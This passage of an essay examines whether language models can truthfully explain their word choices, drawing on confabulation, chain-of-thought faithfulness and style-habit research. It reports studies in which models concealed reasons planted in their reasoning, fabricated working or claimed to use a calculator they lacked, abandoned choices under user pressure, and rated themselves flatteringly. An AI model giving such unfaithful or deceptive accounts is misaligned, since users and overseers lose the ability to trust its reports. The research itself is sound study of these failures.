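Shkolnikov also asked the models why they had chosen their option. Once a choice had appeared in the conversation, the explanation matched it. In another version, the prompt told the model that it had chosen number 8 because 8 was even, and the model gave that reason when asked later. So these models can accurately report a reason that is in the text, where they can reread it. The experiment doesn't show that they could recover a reason that existed only in their activations.

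The same goes for "The night was velvet", since only the random draw made the model write that instead of "The night was still". If asked about its choice, the model may cite the richness of "velvet" in one run and the plainness of "still" in the other. Any preference for richness or plainness was present in both runs, so it can't explain why they differ. Shkolnikov, too, draws on Davidson's distinction between having a reason and acting on it.

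A plan may also fail to explain why a model chose one word over another. At the line break after "grab it", Claude's activations favoured both "rabbit" and "habit". If the model had been sampling its words, two lines, one ending in "rabbit" and the other in "habit", would have been identical until the first random draw that separated them. "I had 'rabbit' in mind before I began" could be true of both lines, so it would not explain why they ended differently.

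But while little favours any one of the ten numbers in this game, the words before a rhyme in a poem may rule out nearly everything except "light", so the draw hardly matters. If the model then gives the explanation "because it rhymes with 'night'", that may be right even though it was put together afterwards, as every explanation of a word choice is. An explanation is only a rationalisation if whatever produced the word had no part in producing the explanation.

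### Defending the other text

The Lund researchers tested people's explanations by handing them a photograph they had rejected. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) adapted the trick to text and tried it on people and language models.

Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies and picked the better one. For four of the pairs, the next page showed the reply they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it, and asked them to justify the choice. They noticed 18 of the 200 switches. In 42 of the other 182 cases, their reasons referred to something found only in the rejected reply, so these were clear confabulations. One person called the substituted reply "specific and accurate" although it contained factual errors. In 69 cases the reasons matched the reply they had chosen, and in 71 they were too vague to match either. Language models first sorted the reasons,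 and the results were then checked manually.

Wu then tested 15 models from eight developers on 200 pairs of replies. Each model chose one reply from each pair and explained its choice. In the next message, Wu congratulated the model on preferring the other reply and asked what made that one stronger. Nine models accepted this false statement in no more than 1.5% of trials. The other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0% of trials.

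A model that accepted the switch could defend it as fluently as a person could. DeepSeek-V3 once called a reply unhelpful and repetitive. When told that it had preferred that reply, it praised the same text as focused, clear and relevant. The two explanations can't both describe one stable judgement, and a user who saw only the second would have had no reason to doubt it.

Most of the models did much better than the people, but they had an easier task. People saw only the substituted reply, while the models could see both replies and their own earlier explanation. To find out how much the explanation helped, Wu had the models first give only the letter of their choice, without explaining it. Acceptance of the switched reply then rose significantly in four models, including DeepSeek-R1, where it went from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still caught the switch almost every time, and one became better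 at it.

Wu concludes that some models notice a switch by comparing it with what they have written, not by monitoring their own preferences. DeepSeek-R1's behavior fits this conclusion well. Its letter was still there and contradicted the false statement, but a single letter is easier to overlook than a paragraph of criticism. A model asked about a poem has even less evidence to check, because a finished line doesn't show which words the model rejected.

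In another condition, the user correctly stated which reply the model had chosen, but called the other one much better and suggested reconsidering. Across the 13 models with usable results, the median rate of switching to the other reply was 91.4%. The models could readily identify their original choice but usually abandoned it, and any reasons they then gave supported the user's preference.

When their answers aren't criticized, models can stick too closely to them. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then let it reconsider. It changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer, and 32.5% of the time when the researchers had replaced that answer with "xx". The preference for the first answer disappeared when they presented it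 as another model's.

These experiments used judgements and facts, so the rates may not carry over to poems. But they identify two influences on a model's account of "velvet" that are unrelated to how it chose the word. The model may defend "velvet" because the word is attributed to it, or criticise the word because the user sounds disappointed.

### Does the text follow the plan?

Many models write out their reasoning before they reply. A reason given there seems more trustworthy, since it can't have come from reading the finished line. But if the reasoning includes "End the second line on 'light', to rhyme with 'night'", and the poem then does so, the plan might have produced the word, or the model might have written "light" anyway.

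A tester can find out by editing the plan. Change "light" to "kite" in the reasoning, let the model continue from that point, and see whether the poem now ends in "kite". *Project Ariadne* (2026) describes the general procedure:

$$a^* = f(q, s_1, \dots, s'_k, \dots, s^*_n)$$

Here $q$ is the request, $s'_k$ is the altered step, and $a^*$ is the new answer. The later steps, up to $s^*_n$, have a star because the model rewrites them after the change. If it kept the original later steps, they might still include "light", and the model could base the poem on them instead of on the edit.

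The test also needs a control, since any edit to the plan might change the poem. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) uses an edit that preserves the meaning. For the couplet, the tester could reword the plan as "Let 'light' close the second line, since it rhymes with 'night'." If "kite" replaces "light" after the first edit but "light" remains after the rewording, the plan's content caused the change.

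*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses a different check. A second system reads the model's reasoning and predicts the model's answer to a changed question. For example, if the model's explanation for choosing "light" is that it rhymes with "night", a reader should be able to predict that the model will replace "light" if the first line ends in "day" instead.

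Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, edited models' reasoning on a large scale. They asked three open models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and inserted a sentence into the reasoning with an instruction to leave out an obvious item and a reason for doing so. The plausible reason for leaving out Einstein was that propagandists and pseudoscientists had misused his name. They then asked the model why it had not mentioned him.

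| Model | Lists with the obvious item, no planted sentence | Lists with it after the plausible sentence | Replies that gave the planted reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 43.6% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 7.1% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 13.9% | 14.2% |

The reasoning clearly affected the lists, but when asked, two of the three models usually gave another explanation, such as wanting a range of scientific fields. When the planted reason was that the model hated humans, only 1.0% to 17.9% of replies mentioned it. At least one model could still read the planted sentence when asked, because its reply described an instruction in its private reasoning. Hao and colleagues also found that activation patterns linked to deception were strong during the false explanations. If those patterns do indicate deception, some of these replies were concealment rather than confabulation.

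The last column appears to include every list, even those where the model ignored the planted sentence and named Einstein, which would make DeepSeek-R1 look less candid than it was. Each planted sentence also combined an instruction with a reason, and the two Qwen models obeyed almost equally whether the reason was sensible or hateful. The instruction may therefore explain nearly all of the effect, and the reason very little. In that case, a fully accurate answer would have been "my reasoning told me to leave him out".

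A plan for a poem can fail in the same way. If the plan is to end on "light" because "light" suggests hope, the model may use the word but ignore the reason. Changing "light" to "kite" would test only whether the model follows the word. To test the reason, the tester would have to leave the word out, write "end on an image of hope" in one plan and "end on an image of loss" in another, and compare the endings.

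### What the reasoning leaves out

The poem may follow the plan exactly even if the plan omits the real cause of the word. Lindsey and colleagues found Claude 3.5 Haiku doing something similar in arithmetic. The problem was to multiply the cosine of 23423 by 5, and Claude can't calculate that cosine directly. The user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Claude wrote its working in the usual order and gave the cosine as 0.8. The trace showed that it had started from the user's 4 and divided by 5 to get a cosine that would produce that answer.

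When the user suggested no answer, Claude claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the trace suggested it had guessed. On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, its written working matched its computation. All three pieces of reasoning came before the answer, but only the last was accurate. Similarly, if a user mentions that they would love the poem to end on "light", the model could write a paragraph about harbours, darkness and hope as if that reasoning had led it to the word.

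Researchers have measured how often this happens by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. They keep the cases where the hint changed the model's answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the approach to Miles Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that a suggested answer, or a pattern in the positions of the correct answers, could sway models without appearing in their explanations. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two models that, unlike the earlier ones, were trained to reason at length. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

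Young repeated the test on 12 open models with 498 questions. The proportion of reasoning that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so newer models can acknowledge hints much more often than the 2025 results suggested. However, the figures depend on how acknowledgements are identified. Three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

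How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. They acknowledged hints based on the user's opinion in 53.9% of cases. Young also cites a logic-puzzle experiment by Cornish and Rogers, in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If that pattern holds for writing, models would rarely mention most influences on a poem, because most are helpful. If a user mentions velvet curtains early in a conversation, that may be why the model uses "velvet" later. The model might refer only to the word's richness in its reasoning, just as the students who had learned "ocean-moon" said that Tide was a well-known detergent.

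A model may acknowledge a hint in its reasoning but not in its reply. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning Young examined but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models recognise the hint and suppress it in the reply. A milder explanation is that replies omit the hint because they are shorter and focus on the question. In either case, someone who reads only the reply gets a less complete account than the model wrote in its reasoning.

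### Plans for stories

Solving a problem and writing a story seem to call for different kinds of reasoning. *R2-Write* (2026) reports only modest gains from reasoning before open-ended writing. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify the reasoning steps of Qwen3 and DeepSeek models. The models often checked an answer or went back to try something else on mathematics problems, but hardly ever did either on writing tasks, where they mostly set themselves smaller goals.

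Such reasoning tended to list plans for the poem and leave out rejected words, which are the most informative part of a poet's notebook. A plan like "Use sensory detail in the second stanza" might influence a poem, but it doesn't explain why the model chose "velvet" over "still" if it wrote down neither word before the final version.

Longer works also drift away from their plans. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) compared generated chapters with the plans for them. The first chapter followed its plan most closely, scoring 73.1%, and later chapters tended to score lower. The first chapter's plan was also more closely tied to the plan for the whole book, which may explain part of its higher score. If a model explains a scene in a late chapter by pointing to the outline, the scene may not be in the outline.

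Even a perfect score would show only that the text matched the plan. A model asked for a detective story might plan a body in the library and then write one, even though it would have done so without a plan. In *Plan-and-Write* (2025), planning and counting words beforehand didn't reliably help models reach a target length for stories, and five of the six models came closer with an ordinary prompt. So a goal can be explicit in the plan and still have little effect on the result.

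*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compares 500-word stories from pairs of models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and its reasoning counterpart DeepSeek-R1. The researchers removed R1's reasoning before the judges read its stories. This is a sensible way to test whether reasoning goes with better fiction. Testing whether the reasoning explains a particular sentence would require keeping the reasoning, changing one part of it and comparing the sentences that follow.

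### When a draft contains the true reason

Gemini told Comșa and Shanahan that it had revised its elephant poem, but no draft existed. Suppose instead that a model drafts the second line as "and searched the harbour for a single lamp", writes "'lamp' doesn't rhyme with 'night'", and changes the word to "light". This is much better evidence of why it chose "light", because "lamp" was a real alternative and the objection to it was in the text before "light" appeared.

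The objection could still be an excuse. To check, the tester could keep the draft as far as "lamp" but change the first line to "She kept her window open to the damp". If the model usually keeps "lamp", the missing rhyme was the reason it had replaced the word. If it still switches to "light", something else caused the change.

A tester with access to a model's reasoning can change its draft and have it resume from any point, as often as they like. We can't send Wilfred Owen back to the moment before he crossed out "dead" and give him a different first line. But a poet's notebook has an advantage too, because Owen had no need to make his presentable. A model that drafts in front of a user may produce the revisions people expect to see, including a weak first version written only so that it can be improved.

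Revisions that a user asks for are easier to explain. If the user says "velvet" is too ornate and the model changes it to "still", the request is a visible cause, and the model can truthfully say "I changed it because you wanted something plainer." Deleting the request and sampling again will show how often the model would have made the change anyway.

A written plan or draft therefore contains the true reason for a word if the reason appears before the word, changing the reason changes the word, and rewording the reason without changing its meaning leaves the word the same. The model's later explanation is true only if it gives that same reason, which the models that left out Einstein often failed to do. A user who can read the draft doesn't need the later explanation, but Claude's users see at most a summary of the reasoning, which might leave out "lamp".

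Even when a draft passes these tests, part of the question remains, which is why the model wrote that plan. It sampled the plan's words in the same way as the poem's. If the plan was to end a line on "light", that can be the true reason the line ends there, but the model may have planned "light" rather than "sight" because of a random draw.

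## Does a model know where its habits of style come from?

A random draw can explain why one poem has "velvet" where another has "still", but not why the same few words recur in thousands of unrelated pieces. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) had four models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-Mini, write 20,000 stories from prompts as bare as "Write a story". Just over half of the stories had a lighthouse, and more than a quarter had a character called Elias. Claude gave 56% of its stories the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

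If a user asks why the keeper is named Elias, the model might reply that the name sounds old and solitary. That could be true of this story. But the answer leaves out that the model was inclined towards the name whatever the story. The model would have trouble noticing this habit because it normally sees one conversation, and the habit shows up only when someone counts names across many.

### Lighthouses, dashes and "delve"

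Language models use some names and phrases far more often than people do. "Elias" was about 900 times as common in Hamilton and Mimno's stories as in 2,700 novels published between 2007 and 2021. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) found that Google's gemma-3-12b used the name "Elara" 85,513 times as often as people do, though the ratio is that high partly because people rarely use the name. Sentences of the form "It's not X, it's Y" were up to 6.3 times as common in model text as in human text. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) calls this pattern by its classical name, epanorthosis, and gives an example: "I am not a consultant. I am an architect of change." Readers also complain about groups of three, but good data on those are harder to find.

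Some famous habits have faded. Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026), in *SlopBench*, tested 18 recent models on emails, essays, social posts and workplace chat, and found that the typical model used "delve" and "tapestry" no more often than people did. "Delve" first became notorious in scientific writing, which they didn't test, so models may still overuse it there.

Em dashes are still common in models' writing. The models' averages ranged from 1.5 to 16.5 per 1,000 words, while the human texts had at most 0.041. But the human texts were old emails, tweets, blog posts and chat messages, and the gap would probably be much smaller in a comparison with published novels. Models also vary widely. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) found no em dashes in Llama's prose and 6.97 per 1,000 words in GPT-4.1's, and even explicitly banning them made little difference to GPT-4.1's rate.

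A model told to avoid a favourite word can settle on another. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, studied the names in 44,782 stories by 20 models. When they gave models a list of names to avoid, the models settled on new ones, many of which appear in no civil register. Letting the models reason before writing did not change their habits. So if a model says it chose "Elias" for the sound, the sound may explain why that name suits the keeper, but not why the model uses so few names.

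### Are the words common in the training text?

The obvious explanation is that models repeat whatever appears most often in their training data. Hamilton and Mimno could check this for OLMo 3 because its developer publishes that data. The table gives uses per million words. The two training-text columns cover only OLMo 3, while the last column covers all four models.

| Word | Published novels | Fiction in pretraining text | Stories in post-training text | Stories the models wrote |
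|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 2,428 |
| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 1,221 |
| lighthouse | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 3,005 |

Frequency alone can't explain these words. The names are more common in the post-training stories, but even there only 3,053 of 78,958 stories contain any of the 11 words that the models favoured most. The share rises from 3.0% in the supervised fine-tuning examples to 10.9% in the reinforcement learning material. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training steers models away from the other stories, many of which involve adult content or copyrighted characters, and leaves harmless ones like those about the lighthouse keeper. They didn't retrain OLMo without the 3,053 stories, so we don't know whether those stories caused the habit.

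An explanation based on training text is more plausible for dashes. *The Last Fingerprint* proposes that models pick up the habit from markdown, the simple code for headings and bullet points that fills much of that text. When told to write plain prose, models drop the headings and bullets but keep the dash, which is also ordinary punctuation. This fits the proposal but doesn't rule out other explanations, such as raters preferring dashes.

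### Do human raters like these words?

In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) investigated whether the stage of post-training that uses people's preferences causes models to overuse certain words. They had versions of a small Llama model from before and after that stage continue the same 9,853 medical abstracts. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 uses per million words to 51.4, and "underscore" from 4.3 to 124.9. The later version had also had other kinds of training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of people's preferences.

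Juzek and Ward therefore tested whether people prefer such words. They made pairs of abstracts with similar content and length, but one abstract in each pair contained many more of the words whose use had increased. They recruited participants from countries such as Kenya, Nigeria and the Philippines because AI companies often hire raters in the Global South. Participants chose the abstract with more of these words in 52.4% of 4,039 comparisons. No individual rater would notice such a slight preference, but training on a very large number of choices could still pick it up.

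The evidence for this preference is weaker than it looks. The main test treats all the choices as independent, although each participant made up to 20 of them. A second analysis allows for differences between participants, but it tests whether the average differs from zero, when it should test whether it differs from 50%. Its figures put the average about one and a half standard errors above 50%, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in eight.

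The result for "nuanced", the word that had risen most, also points the other way. In pairs where it appeared, the abstract with more of the favoured words won only 46.6% of the time, perhaps because "nuanced" stood out. The experiment did not test "delve", because Juzek and Ward removed abstracts containing the best-known AI words.

### How a small bias takes over

Raters might have no particular liking for "underscore" and still narrow a model's style, if they tend to prefer whatever sounds familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They write the score that a reply $y$ to a request $x$ receives as

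$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is how good the reply really is, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the base model would have written it, and $\epsilon$ is noise. If $\alpha$ is above zero, a higher probability under the base model raises the reply's score, even if the reply is no better.

To estimate $\alpha$, they took 6,874 pairs of replies that raters had judged equally correct and checked whether the more probable reply was rated more helpful. It tended to be, and $\alpha$ came out at 0.57 or 0.65 depending on which base model supplied the probabilities. Some of this apparent bias may be good judgement, because equally correct replies can still differ in quality. A clearly organised reply, for example, may be both more helpful and more predictable.

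Training then looks for the model that earns the highest scores, minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. A number $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The best solution is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma} \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

When several replies are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them and cancels, leaving the base model's probability raised to the power $\gamma$ and rescaled. A low temperature has the same effect, but here the change is part of the model, so it applies even at a temperature of 1.

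In the invented probabilities for "The night was", the base model is four times as likely to choose "still" as "velvet". If all four words are equally good and $\alpha = 0.6$, the bonus for "still" is larger than the bonus for "velvet" by $0.6 \times \log 4$, or about 0.83 points. With $\beta = 0.3$, training turns that difference into a factor of $e^{0.83/0.3}$, which is 16, so "still" becomes 64 times as likely as "velvet". A weaker penalty, with $\beta = 0.1$, makes it more than 16,000 times as likely.

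| Next word | Base model | After training, β = 0.3 (γ = 3) | After training, β = 0.1 (γ = 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| still | 40% | 64% | 88% |
| quiet | 30% | 27% | 12% |
| cold | 20% | 8% | 0.7% |
| velvet | 10% | 1% | 0.005% |

To keep its old position relative to "still", "velvet" would have to be better by the full 0.83 points, so the bias matters most in creative writing, where many phrasings are about equally good and familiarity decides between them. These figures are only illustrative, because the real size of $\gamma$ depends on the scale of the ratings and on how far a developer pushes the training.

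Post-training doesn't always narrow a model's output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models' output is more varied than the text it is supposed to match. The paper also cites evidence that narrowing happens mostly during supervised fine-tuning in some model families and during preference training in others.

Like a lower temperature, typicality bias doesn't change how the model ranks words by probability. It can make the most likely word almost certain, but it can't move an unlikely word to the top unless people also think that word is better. It therefore explains stock phrases well but "Elara" poorly, because the name hardly occurs in the pretraining text. It could explain "Elara" if the base model already favoured the name in one narrow setting, such as naming the heroine of a fantasy story, and the chatbot kept writing stories of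 that kind. Otherwise something in post-training must have supplied or rewarded the word.

### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces one habit to a reward of this sort. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models put more and more goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. While training an optional "Nerdy" personality, OpenAI had accidentally given higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures.

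The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Its responses therefore mentioned goblins nearly 80 times as often as the rest. The habit also spread beyond that personality. OpenAI, quoted in Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us*, explains that later training can reinforce a rewarded tic, especially when developers train the model on its own outputs. OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered its data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training and had the habit too.

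Outsiders can't check this account, but it is based on the kind of evidence needed to answer the question. OpenAI compared how often goblins appeared under different personalities and examined what its training had rewarded. A model couldn't have consulted either kind of evidence when asked why it had just compared a software bug to a goblin.

### Three histories, one list

Suppose a post-trained model gives "still" a probability of 64%, as in the middle column of the table. The probabilities in that column could come from an $\alpha$ of 0.6 with a $\beta$ of 0.3, from an $\alpha$ of 0.2 with a $\beta$ of 0.1, or from ordinary training, without raters, on texts in which "still" came next 64% of the time. Even if the model could read every one of its own activations, it would find the preference for "still" but could not tell which history had produced it. Real training runs would leave other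 differences, but nothing in the activations would identify their cause.

People are in much the same position with their accents. A woman from Leeds doesn't remember learning to say "bath" with a short "a", and concentrating on the vowel won't tell her where it came from. She can still infer the right explanation from where she grew up and how people there talk, but anyone who knew those facts could do the same.

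A model can make a similar inference. It has probably read that developers train chatbots on human preferences, so it might say that it overuses a word because raters liked it. This could be correct, but the model would be applying general knowledge about chatbots. In the case of the goblins, that explanation would have left out the Nerdy personality.

### Knowing the habit without knowing the cause

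Models can sometimes describe their own tendencies. The best-known evidence comes from *Tell me about yourself* (2025), by Jan Betley and colleagues, who trained models to behave in particular ways without ever describing the behaviour to them. In one experiment, summarised in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, they trained models to make risky decisions and then asked the models to describe their attitude to choosing between lotteries. The models answered "Risk-seeking". In another, mentioned in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, a model trained on examples of insecure code could state, "The code I write is insecure".

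Lindsey takes this as evidence of privileged access. He also points to a follow-up by Wang and colleagues, in which models could still describe their taste for risk when they had learned it only through a steering vector, a fixed pattern added to the activations. But the pattern may simply make everything related to risk more prominent, which could produce both the risky choice and the word "risk-seeking". The model might then describe anyone else the same way. On either reading, the word shows at most that the model knows it has the tendency, not that it knows the tendency came from training.

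Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, made the comparison needed to test this simpler reading. They asked models how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer when a user objected, then measured how often the models did so. They also asked the models the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". The table shows how well each kind of answer predicted a model's real behaviour across nine sets of tests.

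| What the researchers asked for | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's prediction about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its prediction about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its prediction about AI agents in general, after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, after seeing the same questions | 0.35 |

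The models could partly predict how chatbots behave, but asking them about themselves made their answers more flattering without making them more accurate. They estimated rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The larger models were better at predicting how chatbots behave, but no better at predicting their own behaviour.

None of these behaviours involved style, so the result may not carry over to it. The models that Binder and colleagues trained had an advantage in predicting their own short answers, but models without such training are poor at describing the range of their own outputs. *Verbalized Sampling* gives the example of a model that tells the same joke about a mugged coffee five times out of five. When the user asks instead for five coffee jokes with their probabilities, the model offers five different ones and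 rates each at between 7% and 18%. This method produces more varied jokes, and it raised diversity in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, but the stated probabilities are wrong as a report of which joke the model tells when asked for one.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found the same gap when several answers should have been equally common. The models gave the same answer more than 94% of the time. So if a user asks how likely "velvet" was, any percentage the model gives may be unreliable.

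### Has the model only read about it?

A chatbot asked about its bad writing habits may well name its overuse of "delve". Its training text probably includes many articles complaining about ChatGPT's use of the word, and it may apply those complaints to itself. For many current models, this answer would be out of date, repeating criticism of earlier models. Roongta and colleagues found that the typical model no longer overuses "delve", at least in everyday writing.

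Researchers could test whether a model knows its own habits by asking several models to name their most overused words and comparing each list with counts from that model's writing. No published study seems to have done this. Paech and colleagues found that models from different families overuse different words, so if a model knows its habits, its list should match its own counts better than those of a model from another family. If every model named "delve", "tapestry" and the dash, they would all be repeating what they had read about AI writing. The most convincing evidence would be a model correctly naming a habit that nobody had written about when the developer collected its training text.

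OpenAI added a line about goblins to the instructions that GPT-5.5 receives in Codex, the company's coding tool, according to a post by Ethan Mollick that appears in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*. If a programmer there asked the model about its verbal tics and it mentioned goblins, it could have learned of them from that line. Without the line, that answer might have been evidence that the model knew of the habit without being told.

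## What are a model's stated reasons worth in creative writing?

Suppose Ruth is writing a story about a woman who returns to her late father's house. Ruth asks a model for a sentence about the kitchen, and it suggests "The clock had stopped at twenty past four." When she asks why it chose that time, the model replies that nothing much happens at twenty past four, so the clock looks neglected instead of marking the moment of the father's death.

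Ruth could take this reply as testimony about how the model came to write the phrase, or as criticism that explains what the phrase does in the story.

The model's reply is probably poor evidence of why it chose that time. Many times of day would have suited the sentence, so the choice between them may have been random. If Ruth has the model write the sentence another 20 times and the clock stops at midnight in six of them, the model can't have been trying very hard to pick an uneventful time. The reply is still good criticism, because "midnight" would make the clock ominous and "twenty past four" doesn't. Ruth can confirm this by trying both in the story, without knowing anything about the model.

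A stated reason can also correctly explain a choice without helping the writer judge it. If Ruth had mentioned catching the 4.20 train earlier in the conversation, and the model had taken the time from there, "Because you mentioned your train" would be true, but it would give her no reason to keep the phrase.

Models often present criticism as a report of their own reasons, beginning with "I chose it because". Ruth can delete those words and check whether the rest is true of the page. "Nothing much happens at twenty past four" passes this test. With "I wanted something understated", she can check only whether the phrase is understated, a question she could have asked without the model's help.

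### Asking Eliot about the mermaids

Literary critics debated the value of authors' explanations long before language models existed. In *The Intentional Fallacy*, Wimsatt and Beardsley (1946) argued that the author's intention is "neither available nor desirable" as a standard for judging a literary work. The poem shows what the poet intended if she succeeded, and if she failed, a critic has to look outside the poem for an intention that never took effect in it. They compared judging a poem to judging a pudding or a machine, which only has to work.

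"The Intentional Fallacy" calls a word's meaning, grammar and literary history internal evidence, because they are public and anyone can use them to read the poem. A letter or conversation about why the poet wrote a line is external evidence. The private associations a word had for the author fall in between, and may be part of the word's meaning.

Their main example is T. S. Eliot's "The Love Song of J. Alfred Prufrock", in which Prufrock has heard mermaids singing. John Donne had also written of hearing them. To find out whether Eliot was alluding to Donne, a critic could ask whether the allusion makes sense in the poem, or write to Eliot, who was still alive. Wimsatt and Beardsley thought that Eliot's answer would have nothing to do with the poem, because "critical inquiries are not settled by consulting the oracle."

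Ruth's sentence raises the same question. In Dickens's *Great Expectations*, Miss Havisham stops her clocks at twenty to nine, the moment she learned she had been jilted. If Ruth asks the model whether it had Miss Havisham in mind, the question may prompt a yes. She would do better to ask whether a reminder of Miss Havisham helps her story. It might not, since the model's explanation was that this clock doesn't commemorate anything.

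Wimsatt and Beardsley accepted that a mind causes a poem, and quoted a remark that its words come out of a head, not out of a hat. When a language model uses sampling, chance partly determines some of its words. But Wimsatt and Beardsley's test still applies, because whether a phrase works in the story doesn't depend on how it was chosen.

Ananda Coomaraswamy, who had criticised an earlier version of Wimsatt and Beardsley's argument, held that the artistic question is whether an artist achieved what he intended, and the moral question is whether the work was worth making. They replied that, by this standard, a skilful murder would be as great an artistic success as a skilful poem. Annabel Patterson's "Intention" (1990) portrays them as claiming for critics the sole right to evaluate literature, at a time when English was becoming an academic discipline. That may have been their motive, but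 it doesn't show that their argument is wrong.

Satire is a harder case for them. *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) cites research showing that readers understand satirical stories better when they know what the author intended. A reader who takes a satirical sentence literally has misunderstood it, so intention seems to affect what a text means, even if it doesn't determine how good the text is. Wimsatt later said that their principle should cover meaning too, which makes this objection more serious.

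The dispute is mostly about whether intention is a desirable standard. With a model, the more basic problem is finding out what it intended, if anything. If Ruth had written the sentence herself, she could tell a puzzled reader that her own father's clock had stopped at that time. She might misremember the details, but she would be remembering a real clock. The model has no such memory, and its account of what it meant may come entirely from rereading the sentence. So even a critic who thinks authors' intentions matter has little reason to treat the model's explanation as authoritative.

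### Are unexplained choices still choices?

Some people think art depends on how someone made it, not just on whether it works. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang proposes in his *New Yorker* essay *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art* (2024) that art results from making a lot of choices. A 10,000-word story contains roughly 10,000 of them. Someone who types a 100-word prompt makes about 100, and the model has to fill in the rest. It can average the choices other writers have made, which produces bland prose, or imitate one writer, which produces derivative prose.

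Chiang doesn't say that these choices must be made for reasons. He says that writers choose their words "consciously or unconsciously", and that it may be hard to articulate the choices that separate a professional's photographs from an amateur's. If art did require reasons that the artist could state, a model that truthfully explained each of its words would seem to meet the requirement, while many words that came to poets without their knowing why would not. On Chiang's view, a poet who can't explain "velvet" may still have chosen it, and a model's fluent explanation doesn't show that it made a choice.

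Wong (2024), in *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Art*, objects that artists have often given up control on purpose. A Dada artist made a famous collage by dropping strips of paper and pasting them where they landed, and John Cage and Samuel Beckett used chance in composing texts. These examples show that an artist needn't choose every detail, but someone still decided to drop the paper and keep the result. Wong thinks people can make art with AI programs by using them at various stages of their work, though he doesn't claim that a novel generated by a model would automatically be art.

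The Intrinsic Perspective's *Sorry Ted Chiang, humans aren't very original either* applies Chiang's complaint about averages to his own essay and questions how much it differed from what people had already written online. The point about originality is fair, but a writer can still choose every word of an unoriginal essay.

Chiang accepts that someone who selects and revises generated work can be an artist. The film director Bennett Miller, for example, generated more than 100,000 images with OpenAI's DALL-E 2, repeatedly revising his prompts, to arrive at 20 for an exhibition. Chiang finds it harder to imagine a program that would help with a novel in the same way. In a later interview, published as the Center for Digital Humanities' *The Incompatibilities Between Generative AI and Art* (2025), he said he didn't know what a technology that gave writers greater control over sentences would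 look like.

Ruth's conversation suggests that a model's explanation can help a writer choose a phrase even if the explanation is made up. Before she asked about the clock, she hadn't noticed "twenty past four", which the model had filled in. The reply drew her attention to the difference between an uneventful time and an ominous one, and she tried both. If she now keeps the phrase, she has chosen it, even if the model never compared the two.

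This works for as many phrases as she is willing to examine. If she pastes in five pages because they express what she wanted to say, she is more like a student in Chiang's essay who hands in a five-page quotation as her paper. That student hasn't written any of it, even if she agrees with every word.

### Does someone have to mean it?

Chiang also argues that art is communication. An apology doesn't have to be original to be worth something, but the person apologising has to mean it. He gives the example of a Google advert, withdrawn after a backlash, in which a father uses Gemini to write his daughter's fan letter to an Olympic athlete. Nobody expected the letter to be well written, but it mattered that it came from the girl.

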